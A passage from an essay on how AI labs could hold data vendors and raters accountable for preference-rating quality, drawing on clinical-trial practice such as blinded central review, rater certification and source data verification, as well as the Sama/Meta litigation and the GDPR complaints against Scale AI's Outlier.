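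Hennig and colleagues concluded that the companies' oversight covered all relevant areas. Most of the team worked for large drug companies and one member worked for their trade association, so the industry was assessing itself. The survey measured whether companies had charts and plans but didn't test whether these caught problems. It is useful mainly as evidence that companies can run such arrangements across many outsourced studies without work stopping.

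### What labs and vendors promise in public

Labs and large vendors negotiate their contracts in private, so outsiders can read only what companies choose to publish. That covers little of what a buyer would want to know.

Crowd platforms' standard terms tend to leave the risk with the buyer. Amazon Mechanical Turk's participation agreement described Amazon as a venue where requesters and workers dealt with each other, and disclaimed control over the quality of the work. A lab ordering millions of dollars' worth of expert rubrics can presumably get better terms, but service contracts commonly cap a supplier's liability at the fees the customer has paid. Under such a cap, a lab with Lambert's $500,000 contract could recover at most $500,000, however much it had spent on training with the data.

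Large technology companies also publish codes of conduct for their suppliers. The same code usually applies to data vendors, caterers and chip factories, so it covers general matters such as forced labour, safety and bribery. A vendor could comply fully with the code and still deliver a batch of data produced by people with fabricated degrees.

System cards, the documents in which labs describe a new model's testing and safety, occasionally mention raters. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 includes a short passage on crowd workers. Anthropic promises there to work only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay and are committed to safe working practices, and it refers to wellness standards in its agreement with suppliers. The passage covers how vendors treat raters, but it doesn't specify who checks that the raters are qualified or what a vendor owes Anthropic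 if they aren't.

Companies sign stricter terms when the law requires it. Under Article 28 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that processes personal data for a client needs the client's authorisation to subcontract, must submit to audits, and remains fully liable to the client if its subcontractor fails. A vendor may therefore have agreed to these terms to protect R-2081's home address without agreeing to any of them for R-2081's verdict on the lift notices.

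### Sama and Meta in the Kenyan courts

The best-known court test of a client's responsibility concerns how a contractor treated its workers, not the quality of their work. The workers were content moderators in Nairobi who decided whether violent or hateful posts should stay on Facebook. Their employment contracts were with Sama, an outsourcing company that also labelled data for AI, and Meta was Sama's client.

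*Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* (Nothias, 2026) traces the lawsuits against Meta and its contractor Sama. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator from South Africa, sued both companies in May 2022 over pay, working conditions and mental health support. Sama's moderation work for Meta ended in January 2023, and more than 200 people lost their jobs. About 185 moderators sued that March. They called the redundancies a sham and alleged that Meta had told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them. Sama replied in a public statement that it had followed Kenyan law "in every aspect".

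Meta asked the courts to remove it from both cases. *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (Kenya Court of Appeal, 2024) records both sides' arguments. Meta's lawyer argued that its American and Irish companies did not trade in Kenya, and that Sama accepted full responsibility as Motaung's employer. The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, cited an earlier Kenyan case for the principle that whoever assigns and supervises outsourced work cannot escape liability when the work harms someone.

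On 20 September 2024 the court dismissed Meta's appeals, so the cases could go ahead, but it did not decide who was right. Nothias reports that a labour judge had earlier called Meta the "true employer", partly because the moderators used Meta's software, but the appeal judges wrote that whether Meta employed them was a question of fact for a full hearing. The Citizen's *Court of Appeal rules Facebook owner can be sued in Kenyan courts* reports that in a separate decision the appeal judges also set aside orders on the moderators' working conditions, because these were final orders issued at a preliminary stage.

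The lawsuits were still going in March 2026, nearly four years after Motaung filed the first. Mediation had failed by then, although Sama said it had settled separately with about 60 moderators, according to a report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

Sama had given up moderation but still labelled AI data for Meta, as Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026) explains. Meta ended that work in April 2026. Sama tried to keep it, failed, and announced 1,108 redundancies, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). On 9 November, Perrigo's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026) reported on a letter telling creditors that the company was winding down and selling its assets. The letter cited the lawsuits as the cause, though losing so much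 work for Meta seven months earlier probably contributed.

Anyone who wins a judgment against Sama may now have to compete with its other creditors for payment. Even before the liquidation, the claims were large compared with what Sama earned from the work. Internal documents seen by TIME valued its moderation contract with Meta at $3.9 million in 2022. A separate group of 30 former moderators is claiming 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings (about $28 million), according to Muthoni in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. That is roughly seven years of revenue from the contract. Whether the moderators receive any compensation may therefore depend on whether Meta is held responsible for its contractor. After the liquidation, the Oversight Lab, a Kenyan human rights group, similarly complained that outsourcing leaves workers pursuing a contractor while the company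 that benefits stays uninvolved, according to Ngugi (2026) in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*.

A bill in the Kenyan parliament would instead make an outsourcing company liable for its employees' claims and stop it from arguing that someone else benefited from their work, according to a clause quoted by Tech in Africa. The government's majority leader presents the bill as a gain for workers because it would recognise remote workers as employees, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* (Kipruto, 2026) reports that two labour leaders objected in a radio interview that the bill would shield multinational technology companies. The quoted clause doesn't mention the client, but a client could cite it to argue that the outsourcing company is responsible. In July 2026 the bill was at its second reading in the National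 Assembly.

The Court of Appeal left open whether Meta must answer for Sama's workers, but that is no reason for a lab buying feedback data to feel secure. If only the vendor has promised anything about the data, the promise is worth no more than the vendor can pay when someone discovers the fault. If the vendor goes into liquidation, evidence may also be lost, because a company that no longer exists can't show anyone how it checked R-2081's CV.

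### The problem of many hands

Meta's and Sama's positions were unusually clear because only two companies and one set of contracts were involved. More parties can share responsibility for a bad lot of feedback data. Suppose a subcontractor recruited R-2081 without checking the CV, because it thought the vendor would. The vendor's reviewer checked only spelling and format. The lab's purchasing department compared prices, and its researchers assumed that purchasing had looked into the vendor. Everyone did roughly what their manager asked, and the lab trained its model on R-2081's coin-toss ratings.

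In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. Spreading the blame equally doesn't help much, since a small share of blame gives each person little reason to act.

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains*, add that companies often can't see the whole supply chain they belong to. They call the limit of a company's view its accountability horizon. When Scale turned to Mercor for software engineers, a lab that had contracted with Scale might not have been able to see past Scale. Mercor could see further down the chain, but perhaps not far enough to notice a contractor's relative doing the typing.

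Separation between people in a supply chain also affects what they consider their job. In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023), Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers about guidelines for responsible AI. Many thought the questions in these guidelines were outside their responsibility or power to address, and they saw some of the work as belonging to people earlier or later in the chain. The sample is small and includes engineers rather than data vendors' staff, but vendors' staff could plausibly take the same attitude when a delivery is late.

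### A schedule of duties

The clinical remedy is to assign the work before anything goes wrong. For feedback data, the comparable control is a schedule attached to the contract, signed by the lab, the vendor and any subcontractor. It gives each duty to one party, and the lab has every duty that nobody else has accepted. Here are six rows from an invented schedule for the lift notices:

| Duty | Assigned to | Proof |
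|---|---|---|
| Write the instructions and rule on unclear cases | Lab | Dated versions and answers to raters' questions |
| Check raters' identity and experience in property management | Subcontractor | A record of the check for each rater number |
| Repeat those checks on a sample of raters | Vendor | The sample and the results |
| Keep the original record of each judgement | Vendor | Access for the lab on request, and a copy outside the vendor's control |
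| Report a suspected fault to the lab | Vendor | Written notice within two working days |
| Find out which models the lab trained on a faulty lot | Lab | A list of training runs |

The second and third rows divide vetting into two jobs because, if the schedule assigned it to the vendor and subcontractor jointly, each could again assume that the other had done it. The fourth row reflects the Sama case. Under the clinical standard, a contractor agrees to keep essential records for as long as the law or the sponsor requires, but a company in liquidation may be unable to do so, so the lab needs a copy stored elsewhere.

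The most important provision, which is not in the table, is that the lab is responsible for any task the schedule doesn't assign. For example, nobody in this schedule has the job of finding out whether raters consult a chatbot, so the lab has it. The lab can do the work itself, pay the vendor to do it, or decide that the risk is tolerable for a $500,000 order. In each case, someone at the lab has made a decision that others can later ask about. The rule also gives the lab's lawyers a reason to look for gaps before they sign, which is much cheaper than arguing about them afterwards.

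The lab should be responsible for duties the contract does not list, even though the vendor usually knows more about its own raters. Only the lab knows what the data is for, and it decides whether to buy the data and whether to train on it. A vendor that had to answer for every unlisted duty would need to guess how much harm a model it has never seen might do, and would charge more to cover that risk.

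Small buyers may lack the bargaining power to get all this. The schedule is still worth filling in, because it shows them which duties they have been left with and can't perform. They might then order less data, or choose tasks that their own staff can check.

### Does this let vendors off?

Giving the lab ultimate responsibility might suit a vendor, which could supply fake experts and respond to complaints by saying that the lab was responsible.

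The lab's duty to outsiders is separate from the vendor's duty to the lab. Suppose a housing association uses the lab's model and wants to know why it keeps describing cables that don't exist. The lab has to investigate and answer, because it can't send the association to a vendor the association has never heard of. But if the investigation finds that the vendor never repeated the checks on R-2081's group, the lab can claim against the vendor for breaking a specific written promise. Without a schedule listing the vendor's duties, the vendor could reply that it had sold raters' time and that nobody had mentioned repeat checks.

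The objection has some force when the vendor can't pay or doesn't have to. A liability cap may leave the lab with most of the loss, and a bankrupt vendor may leave it with all of it. The lab can reduce this risk by holding back part of each payment until it has examined the batch, or by requiring the vendor to carry insurance.

This argument is stronger when a vendor serves many labs. The FDA can act against a contract research organization on behalf of everyone who might hire it. A lab that catches a vendor supplying unqualified raters can get a refund and end the contract, but if it keeps the matter confidential, the vendor may assign the same raters to another lab the following week.

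## Choosing, identifying and instructing the raters

Even if the subcontractor confirms that R-2081 spent eight years managing flats, the lab still doesn't know whether R-2081 can compare two notices the way the lab wants. Cancer and psychiatric trials are a closer match to this problem than the blood pressure trial, in which the nurse reads a number off a machine. Results in cancer and psychiatric trials often depend on someone's opinion of a scan or of a patient's mood, so sponsors have had to work out whose opinion to use and what to do when two people disagree.

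### Reading scans in cancer trials

In many cancer trials, radiologists compare scans taken months apart to judge whether a patient's tumours have grown. Under the usual criteria, called RECIST, the cancer has progressed if the combined diameter of a few selected tumours has risen by at least 20%, or if a new tumour has appeared. The patient's doctors may know whether the patient received the drug, and may hope that it works. Sponsors therefore often use blinded central reading, in which separate radiologists read the scans without knowing the treatment and usually without knowing anything else about the patient's health. The equivalent for R-2081 would be not knowing which model wrote each notice.

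The FDA's *Clinical Trial Imaging Endpoint Process Standards* (2018), which is guidance rather than law, encourages sponsors to write an imaging charter. This document sets out how many radiologists will read the scans, what qualifications they need, how they will train and what they may know about the patient. The sponsor can limit the number of scans in one session, because tired radiologists read less well. It can also mix test images with the real ones, and retrain or replace anyone who reads the test images badly. When a radiologist finishes a scan, the software locks the verdict, so a later rereading can't overwrite it.

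In the usual design, two radiologists read every scan without consulting each other. If they disagree on something important, such as the date the cancer progressed, a third radiologist chooses between their assessments.

In *Radiologists and Clinical Trials*, Schmid, Raunig and colleagues (2021) put the normal rate of disagreement between two experts at 25% to 40%, and found that it had hardly changed in 70 years. In one case they describe, a radiologist measured an increase of 19.7% and recorded stable disease, while a colleague measured 20.1% in a single brain tumour and recorded progression. A third radiologist, brought in to settle the disagreement, chose stable disease. Nobody had been careless, but the two measurements fell on either side of the 20% threshold for progression.

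Beaumont, Iannessi and colleagues (2021), in *Blinded Independent Central Review (BICR) in New Therapeutic Lung Cancer Trials*, analysed six trials with 1,833 patients. The two radiologists disagreed about the date of progression for 32.9% of the patients. Reviewers attributed 74.2% of the disagreements they examined to medically justifiable differences and the rest to errors. The team worked for the company whose platform the radiologists used, so it may have judged the radiologists leniently.

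Goldmacher, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) found in *Setting the standard* that hospitals and central radiologists disagreed less in 39 trials run by Merck. The two differed on whether the cancer had progressed at all in 17.7% of 20,908 cases, though that is an easier question than when it progressed. The rate ranged from 11.8% for melanoma to 22.8% for liver cancer. It was almost the same whether or not the hospital doctors knew the treatment, so knowing it was probably not the main cause of disagreement. Goldmacher and colleagues advise against setting a single limit on disagreement for all cancers. A lab would be equally unwise to require as much agreement on the tone of a notice as on whether a computer program runs.

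### Interviewing patients in psychiatric trials

In a depression trial, a clinician interviews the patient and scores the answers on a scale, and there is no scan to check the score against later. Patients usually need a minimum score to enter, so a site that is short of patients has a reason to round borderline scores up. Once those patients are enrolled, that reason disappears and their scores fall back. People on placebo then seem to recover, which makes it harder to tell a useful drug from a useless one.

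In *Site versus centralized raters in a clinical depression trial* (2010), Kobak, Leuchter and colleagues had two clinicians interview each patient, one at the site and one by video, without knowing each other's scores. Of the patients who qualified for the trial on the site's score, 35% did not qualify on the remote clinician's. Among patients on placebo, 28% improved by more than half on the sites' scores, compared with 14% on the remote scores.

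The gap is large, but chance probably explains part of it. If a trial admits only people with high scores on an imprecise scale, some of those scores are high by luck, and a second interviewer will tend to score those people lower. Kobak also worked for MedAvante, which sold remote ratings.

*Audio-digital recordings for surveillance in clinical trials of major depressive disorder* (Targum and Catania, 2019) reports much less inflation. Clinicians in five trials recorded their interviews, and remote clinicians scored 3,736 of the recordings without knowing the site, the visit or the first score. At the screening visit, the sites' scores averaged 31.9 out of 60 and the remote scores averaged 31.0. But the method can miss some inflation, because a leading question would sway both scores and the site clinicians knew that someone might listen.

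The recordings were more useful for finding individual clinicians who needed help. Over all visits, 6.7% of paired scores differed by more than six points, usually because the site clinician had misapplied the scoring rules or rushed the interview. Nearly all of these clinicians scored better after a telephone call, and three who didn't improve were removed from the trials. Rushing may be fairly common. *Rating the raters*, by Engelhardt, Feiger and colleagues, found that 39% of an earlier set of 104 recorded interviews from two drug trials took ten minutes or less, an average of at most about 35 seconds for each of the scale's 17 items.

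Experience is a weak guide to who will score well. In *Evaluating rater competency for CNS clinical trials* (2006), 1,241 people scored videotaped interviews at training meetings. Among the 485 attending for the first time, those with more clinical experience did not score clearly better. People who had attended several training sessions did score better, though some of that may be selection, since people who score badly may stop coming. The study is still a good reason not to accept experience in place of a test.

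Training also wears off. *Quantifying rater drift on the HAM-D* (Rothman, Yavorsky and colleagues, 2011) tested 167 people straight after a course and found 99.3% agreement with experts' scores, which fell to 87% a year later. Their consistency with one another barely changed, from 0.752 to 0.730 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so comparing them only with one another would have revealed little of the decline. The evidence is thin, as it comes from a conference abstract and two taped interviews, but some trials guard against this decline anyway. In *Multisite randomised controlled trial of trauma-focused cognitive behaviour therapy for psychosis*, assessors must reach more than 80% agreement with the trial's coordinators on training videos before they start, and the coordinators repeat their checks every four to six months.

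### How labs and vendors choose raters

Labs publish little about the raters they use. The best-known account is OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, for which it hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance site Upwork. OpenAI screened candidates by having them flag sensitive text and rank model answers, and looked for roughly 75% agreement with its researchers on each task. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive requests and listed the topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge.

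The screening test assessed raters on the actual task, which a CV check cannot do, but it favours people who think like OpenAI's researchers. It also had no obvious effect on consistency. A second group of raters from the same suppliers, who took no screening test, agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened group did.

NVIDIA described a similar procedure for HelpSteer, a public dataset of answers rated by Scale AI's raters, which it released in 2023. Candidates took an English assessment and a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample answers. For HelpSteer3, in 2025, NVIDIA used separate pools of specialists for science, programming and languages other than English. The same year, OpenAI required the professionals who worked on GDPval, its benchmark of office work, to have at least four years' experience in their occupation. They also had to pass a video interview,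 a background check and a quiz after training.

These are research datasets and benchmarks that the companies wanted outsiders to trust. No lab seems to have published an equally full account of the raters behind a current commercial chatbot.

On an expert marketplace such as Mercor, applicants upload a CV and talk to an AI interviewer. This is cheap and lets the vendor ask thousands of people comparable questions. But it measures how well applicants talk about their work, and they can read the answers off another chatbot. In *A new approach to rater training and certification*, Kobak, Lipsitz and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in psychiatry by testing people's interviewing as well as their knowledge of the rating scale. Half an hour of supervised comparisons would test a rater's practical skill in the same way.

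Labs must also decide how many raters they want. The review *The use of videoconferencing with patients with psychosis* estimates that eight to ten remote interviewers could replace the 60 to 75 that a 30-site clinical trial normally uses, a number small enough to make thorough training practical. A small pool would suit a lab that wants drug interactions checked, but on matters of taste the model would mostly learn the preferences of those few raters.

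### Instructions that change during the work

OpenAI revised its InstructGPT instructions during the project. It told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. R-2081's choice of the kinder notice is easy to defend under the earlier rule, but the invented cable should count heavily against it under the later one. This means nobody can judge a rater's choice without knowing which instructions the rater had.

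People also miss updates to instructions. Schmid and colleagues describe a prostate cancer trial in which several radiologists kept using the old edition of the criteria after a new one came out. The trial's managers had the scans read again, sent the radiologists for refresher training and filed a plan to prevent a recurrence. They could do this because the trial had specified an edition and somebody noticed the mismatch. If a rater misses an update to a shared document, the recorded rating doesn't show it.

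### Identity checks and the complaints against Outlier

A qualification test is useless if one person passes it and another does the work. Vendors have had to deal with stolen and borrowed accounts, so they have good reason to verify raters' identities. These checks also have drawbacks, which mostly affect honest raters.

On 27 October 2026 the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. They concern Outlier, Scale's platform for freelance raters. Outlier has more than 900,000 raters, according to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026). The complaints make three main allegations under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

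The first is about tracking. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) lists TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook among the outside services that allegedly receive details such as IP addresses and page information while people work. *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of a Reuters report, reports up to 19 trackers and recordings of keystrokes and mouse movements. DiPLab, a Paris research group that worked with noyb, found that someone could rebuild the recordings into a video of a whole work session.

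The complaints are also about biometric checks. Raters must send identity documents and a video of their face to a company called Persona, and allegedly have to repeat this without being told why. noyb also alleges that four raters asked for the personal data Scale held on them and got no answer.

Scale rejected the allegations the next day. Popular AI reports that Scale told Reuters it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. Scale said the checks prevent fraud, protect clients' secrets and make sure it pays people correctly. It also denied selling raters' personal data or using it to train customers' models. No regulator has ruled on the complaints, and Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, asks whether regulators will fine a company with no base in the EU.

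Outlier acknowledges some of the monitoring in its own policies. Popular AI quotes a notice from August 2026 about a screen-recording tool that some projects require. The tool takes a screenshot about once a minute, which can include other tabs and private messages, and sometimes records video. Scale normally deletes the screenshots after seven days and the video after 90. Raters switch the tool on themselves, and those who refuse can't do paid work on that project. An automated detection can lead Scale to suspend an account or withhold pay, and in severe cases a single screenshot can be enough.

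Scale stresses in its public reply that raters agree to all this, but the notice gives a different legal ground for the screen recording, legitimate interests, which requires a company to weigh its needs against the rights of the people it monitors. A lab can weigh the same two things when deciding which checks it wants its vendor to make.

### Which checks are proportionate

Advertising trackers are the easiest case to judge. They don't show whether a rater is qualified or paying attention, so a lab has no quality-assurance reason to want them.

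For expert work, it is reasonable to check a rater's identity at registration and again if their bank account or country of login changes, for example. But a face check only shows who was at the desk at the time, not whether that person understands drug interactions or who did the rating an hour later. To vet a physician, the vendor could look up the licence in a public register and then arrange a short video call with another physician, who would soon notice an impostor.

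Screenshots are harder to justify for ordinary work. R-2081 spent 2 minutes 10 seconds on the lift notices, so the tool would have taken about two screenshots. They might show a chatbot in another window, but not one on a phone, and they might also show a message from R-2081's doctor. The intrusion may be worth it to protect a client's confidential documents, but it probably isn't for notices about lifts. In either case, a person should look at the evidence before the vendor stops anyone's pay, especially since Scale's files recorded contractors it had banned by mistake.

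The psychiatric trials suggest a less intrusive method. They recorded the interview, which was the work itself, and had someone else score it. A vendor could call each rater for ten minutes, show them three pairs like the ones they have been judging, and ask them to choose and explain. For a hundred raters this would take a specialist about 17 hours, a small item in a $500,000 order. The vendor would learn nothing about the raters' private lives, and the calls would catch most people who can't do the work at all, though not someone who can do it but usually lets a chatbot do it.

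### A rating protocol

As with the imaging charter, a lab could approve a rating protocol before the first lot. The protocol would contain the instructions, with a version number and date, and the rules for who may apply them.

For the lift notices, the qualification test might have 40 pairs of answers from the lab's own model. In 25 of them, one answer plainly breaks a written rule, and a candidate has to catch nearly all of these. In the other 15, the instructions allow either choice, so the marker checks only whether the candidate's reason fits the text. Someone other than the recruiter should mark the test, because a recruiter with 1,200 places to fill faces a temptation to pass weak candidates, much as a trial site short of patients faces a temptation to enrol ineligible ones.

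Good Clinical Practice requires an investigator to keep a record of the people to whom they delegate important trial work. A vendor can keep a similar list of authorised raters. These entries are invented:

| Rater | May do | Reason | Latest instructions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-2081 | Compare notices | Employer confirmed eight years in property management; 37 out of 40 on the test | Version 3 |
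| R-2114 | Compare notices and settle disagreements | Twelve years in housing; agreed with the lab on 20 trial disputes | Version 3 |
| R-2150 | Nothing until retrained | Has not taken the test on the new rule | Version 2 |
| R-2163 | Check notices for invented facts | Passed that part of the test only | Version 3 |

The vendor's software should offer tasks only to people on the list, since an unenforced list would not have kept the manager's relatives off Mercor's project.

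R-2150's entry shows what happens after the instructions change. Suppose that in the third week the lab adds a rule that an answer with an invented fact loses to one without. The instructions become version 3, and every rater has to judge a few pairs that the new rule decides before continuing. Correcting a spelling mistake wouldn't require this. The lab also has to decide what to do with its existing verdicts. In this case, it needs new verdicts only on pairs that contain an invented fact, and it should keep the old verdicts on file under version 2.

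### When raters disagree about values

Raters should lock their verdicts before anyone discusses them, rather than talk over a disagreement until they agree. Schmid and colleagues report that when radiologists confer before recording a verdict, regulators don't accept it as a reading by several people, because the radiologists have produced one opinion between them. That opinion may simply be the more confident person's.

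Even then, a third rater can't always settle a disagreement the way a third radiologist does. The sponsor needs one date of progression per patient, and the tumour has presumably either grown or not. But if one property manager puts tact first and another puts accuracy first, there may be no correct answer for a third to find. Having the third choose between them would record that person's values as if they were a correction.

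It would also teach the reward model to treat a divided verdict as unanimous. Suppose ten careful raters split six to four in favour of notice A. If the lab keeps all ten verdicts, the reward model fits them best by giving A a 60% chance of winning, which means scoring it about 0.4 points above B. If the lab replaces them with ten verdicts for A, training on that pair keeps pushing the scores further apart.

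Discarding disputed pairs is a milder version of the same thing. When NVIDIA collected preferences for HelpSteer2, it asked three to five people about each pair, kept the three most similar verdicts, and dropped the roughly 10% of pairs where even those three differed widely. This probably removed many mistakes, but it can also remove the verdicts of a minority who read the answers well.

Sometimes a lab wants every rater to apply the same view. It may have decided that its model must never invent facts, even to be kind, in which case a rater who puts tact first is breaking a rule. In 2022 Röttger and colleagues called this prescriptive annotation, as opposed to descriptive annotation, where the buyer wants to know what different people think. A lab can buy either, but it has to tell the raters which one they are doing.

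The protocol can then send each disagreement through the same steps:

1. The third rater reads both locked verdicts and the reasons, and checks whether either rater misread an answer or broke a written rule. If so, it is an error. The third rater enters a correction beside the original, and the vendor retrains the person if it keeps happening.
2. If nobody broke a rule, the question goes to the lab. The lab may have a view that it forgot to write down, in which case it issues a new version of the instructions.
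3. If the lab has no view, both verdicts stand and go into the lot as a split.

A careless rater could exploit the third step by claiming to have unusual values. One way to check is to remove the invented cable from notice A and show the rater the pair again a week later, among other work. Someone who chose B because of the cable should now tend to choose A, and someone who chose A for its tact should choose A again. A rater choosing at random won't follow either pattern consistently. One pair proves little, since even radiologists contradict their own earlier readings in about a fifth of cases, according to research from 1959 that Schmid and colleagues quote. A dozen altered pairs would be fairly convincing.

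The lab's own staff should also reread a sample of the disagreements that the vendor classifies as legitimate. A vendor has to pay for retraining when it admits an error but not when it reports a difference in values, so it has a financial incentive to report errors as differences in values.

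## Records that trace each label to its source

To review a disagreement about the lift notices, the lab's staff need both original verdicts, the exact text each rater saw and the version of the instructions each used. A delivery file that contains only "A beat B" has none of this. Researchers running clinical trials keep such details for every important measurement, and decades of checking them have shown which checks are worth the money.

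### What makes a clinical record trustworthy

Section 2.12 of the European Medicines Agency's edition of Good Clinical Practice requires source records, such as a patient's chart, to be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original, accurate and complete. For a blood pressure reading, this means that the chart identifies the nurse, other people can read the entry, and the nurse made it at the time. The entry should be the first record of the reading rather than a later copy. It should give the number shown on the machine and include any second reading, even an unwelcome one.

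The standard lets nurses correct mistakes as long as the corrections stay visible. A nurse who wrote 152 instead of 125 can correct the entry, but the 152 must remain readable, with an explanation if one is needed. In a computer system, an audit trail automatically logs who changed what, when and, where applicable, why.

The investigator decides before the trial starts what will count as the source record. If a nurse writes a reading on paper and types it up later, the site needs to know that the paper is the source, or it may throw the paper away. The standard also discourages unnecessary copying, since each copy can introduce a mistake.

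Section 4 covers the computer systems. Users get only the access their job requires, and lose it when they no longer need it. The system logs new accounts and changes to permissions, and nobody may switch off the audit trail. Someone must review the trail as a planned activity. When data move between systems, both sides check that nothing changed in transit.

Under clause 3.16.1, the sponsor must not have exclusive control of the data that sites enter. The sponsor has the most to gain from better-looking results, and with exclusive control it could alter the data undetected.

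Annex 2, which the European Medicines Agency adopted in June 2026, takes effect in the EU on 15 January 2027. It says sponsors of trials that collect data remotely, for example through video visits or wearable sensors, should pay special attention to security and privacy. When a trial uses data from hospitals' existing records, the sponsor must be able to trace a figure to its source and through every later step. Sponsors normally work with coded data, but for a key outcome they may need the source record itself, for example to confirm that a heart attack happened, and they have to arrange that access with whoever owns the records. According to the annex, some of this may also apply to data collected remotely. A lab whose raters work at home on a vendor's software is in much the same position as a sponsor collecting data remotely.

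### Comparing the data with the chart

In clinical trials, source data verification means comparing the figures in the trial's database with the source records. Sponsors long checked most of their data this way, which required sending people to hospitals to read charts. Visits made mainly for verification can account for up to a quarter of a trial's cost, according to Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues in *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials* (2014).

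The team analysed 1,168 completed studies from 53 sponsors. Only 3.7% of the data changed for any reason after the site first entered them, and verification changed a median of 1.1%. The true figure for verification may be lower, because the team credited it with any otherwise unexplained correction made soon after a check.

Monitors' visits were more useful for finding events that a site had failed to enter. Computer checks can flag an impossible blood pressure, but they can't detect a fall that nobody recorded. Sites entered 7.5% of adverse events (medical problems during the trial) within a day of a monitor's check and 11.8% within a week, though they might have entered some of these anyway.

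Sheetz and colleagues also examined 1,376 major or critical audit findings from eight companies. About 11% concerned verification and 39% concerned source data review, which means reading the records to check whether the site followed the protocol. They concluded that sponsors should do less verification and more review. This part of their argument is weak, because monitors had presumably corrected many copying errors before the auditors arrived. The team worked for drug companies, which would save money by verifying less, and for Medidata, which sells trial software.

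### Randomised comparisons of monitoring

Better evidence comes from ADAMON, a German study described in *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017). Researchers randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 academic trials to extensive or risk-adapted monitoring. Under extensive monitoring, monitors verified all the data for every patient. Under risk-adapted monitoring, they confirmed that patients existed and had consented, then checked other key data for at least a fifth or a half of them, depending on the trial's risk and any problems at the site. Auditors who didn't know which monitoring a site had received later examined the files of 1,618 patients.

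| | Extensive | Risk-adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Sites audited | 76 | 80 |
| Patients audited | 755 | 863 |
| Patients with at least one major fault | 64% | 59% |
| Average monitoring visits per site | 5.4 | 2.7 |

After adjustment for differences between trials and sites, the two regimes were almost equal. The results rule out a benefit of more than about eight percentage points from extensive monitoring, which took 2.7 times as long on site. Neither regime seems to have prevented faults, since later patients at a site didn't have consistently fewer of them. The share of patients with a major fault ranged from 18% to 99% across trials, and Brosteanu and colleagues attribute some of this to needlessly complicated protocols.

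ADAMON excluded high-risk trials, so its results don't justify light monitoring in all trials. Extensive monitoring may also have been better at finding missing reports. Among serious adverse events that sites reported late or not at all, 18% were never reported under extensive monitoring, compared with 31% under lighter monitoring.

OPTIMON, a French randomised study of the same question, covered low- and intermediate-risk research. Its planned enrolment was about 1,800 patients, according to Veeva's copy of its registry entry, *Optimisation of monitoring for clinical research studies*. Cochrane's 2021 review, *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials*, pooled two large studies that compared risk-based with extensive monitoring. The risk of a major or critical fault was 1.03 times as high with risk-based monitoring (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.33). The number of patients with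 a serious fault could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth lower to a third higher under risk-based monitoring.

### Why trials stopped checking everything

During the pandemic, I-SPY COVID, an American trial of treatments for severe COVID-19, relied on a short daily checklist and central safety reviews instead of source data verification, because monitors could not visit hospitals. After the trial's treatment arms had closed, a government funder required verification. *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* (Abbasi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that staff checked 340,532 data fields and changed 1,234 of them, or 0.36%. This took 61,073 hours and cost $6.1 million, nearly $5,000 per correction. The corrections changed the recorded day of recovery for nine patients but did not change the conclusions about any drug. Sites and monitors chose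 which patients to check, so the sample may not have been typical.

Some hospitals had begun sending laboratory results and medication lists to the database automatically. After the change, their error rate fell slightly, from 0.37% to 0.29%, without anyone having to reread charts.

Most errors that verification finds are random slips, which seldom favour one treatment over another. Verification can also miss more serious problems. *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* (Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues, 2012) compared one trial's results with and without full verification. According to Sheetz and colleagues' summary, the main conclusions stayed the same, and full verification missed four ineligible patients.

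American and European regulators also encouraged risk-based monitoring in 2013, and the international standard included it from 2016, according to *Monitoring in practice*, a survey of British academic trials. The current standard lets monitors check a sample of the data, concentrate on what matters most, and check more when they find problems.

But sponsors reduced verification without knowing how many serious errors the dropped checks would have caught. *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research*, a 2024 review, found no absolute measure of how accurately people verify data against its source.

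### What is the source record of a preference?

Nobody can inspect rater R-2081's preference directly, so the closest equivalent to a chart entry is the first record the rating software makes when R-2081 submits a choice, together with whatever was on the screen. The row in the vendor's delivery file is a copy. Before it reaches the lab, a reviewer may have changed the choice, and a program may have merged several verdicts or reformatted the file.

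If a conversion program swaps the labels A and B while reformatting a lot, it reverses every preference in that lot, and the file still looks normal. Comparing the delivered rows with the source records would reveal the swap.

Labs can verify their records more cheaply than drug companies can. Abbasi and colleagues put the cost of verification at $18 per field because people had to search hospital records. A choice between two notices is electronic from the start, so a program can compare every row in a lot with its source record for almost nothing. The clinical evidence against checking everything applies mostly to checks done by paid staff. Labs should use a program to verify all the labels and save their staff's time for reading a sample, much as Sheetz and colleagues recommend for trials.

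### What one label should carry

A fuller version of the record for the lift notices might look like this. The entries are invented.

| Field | Entry | What someone can check with it |
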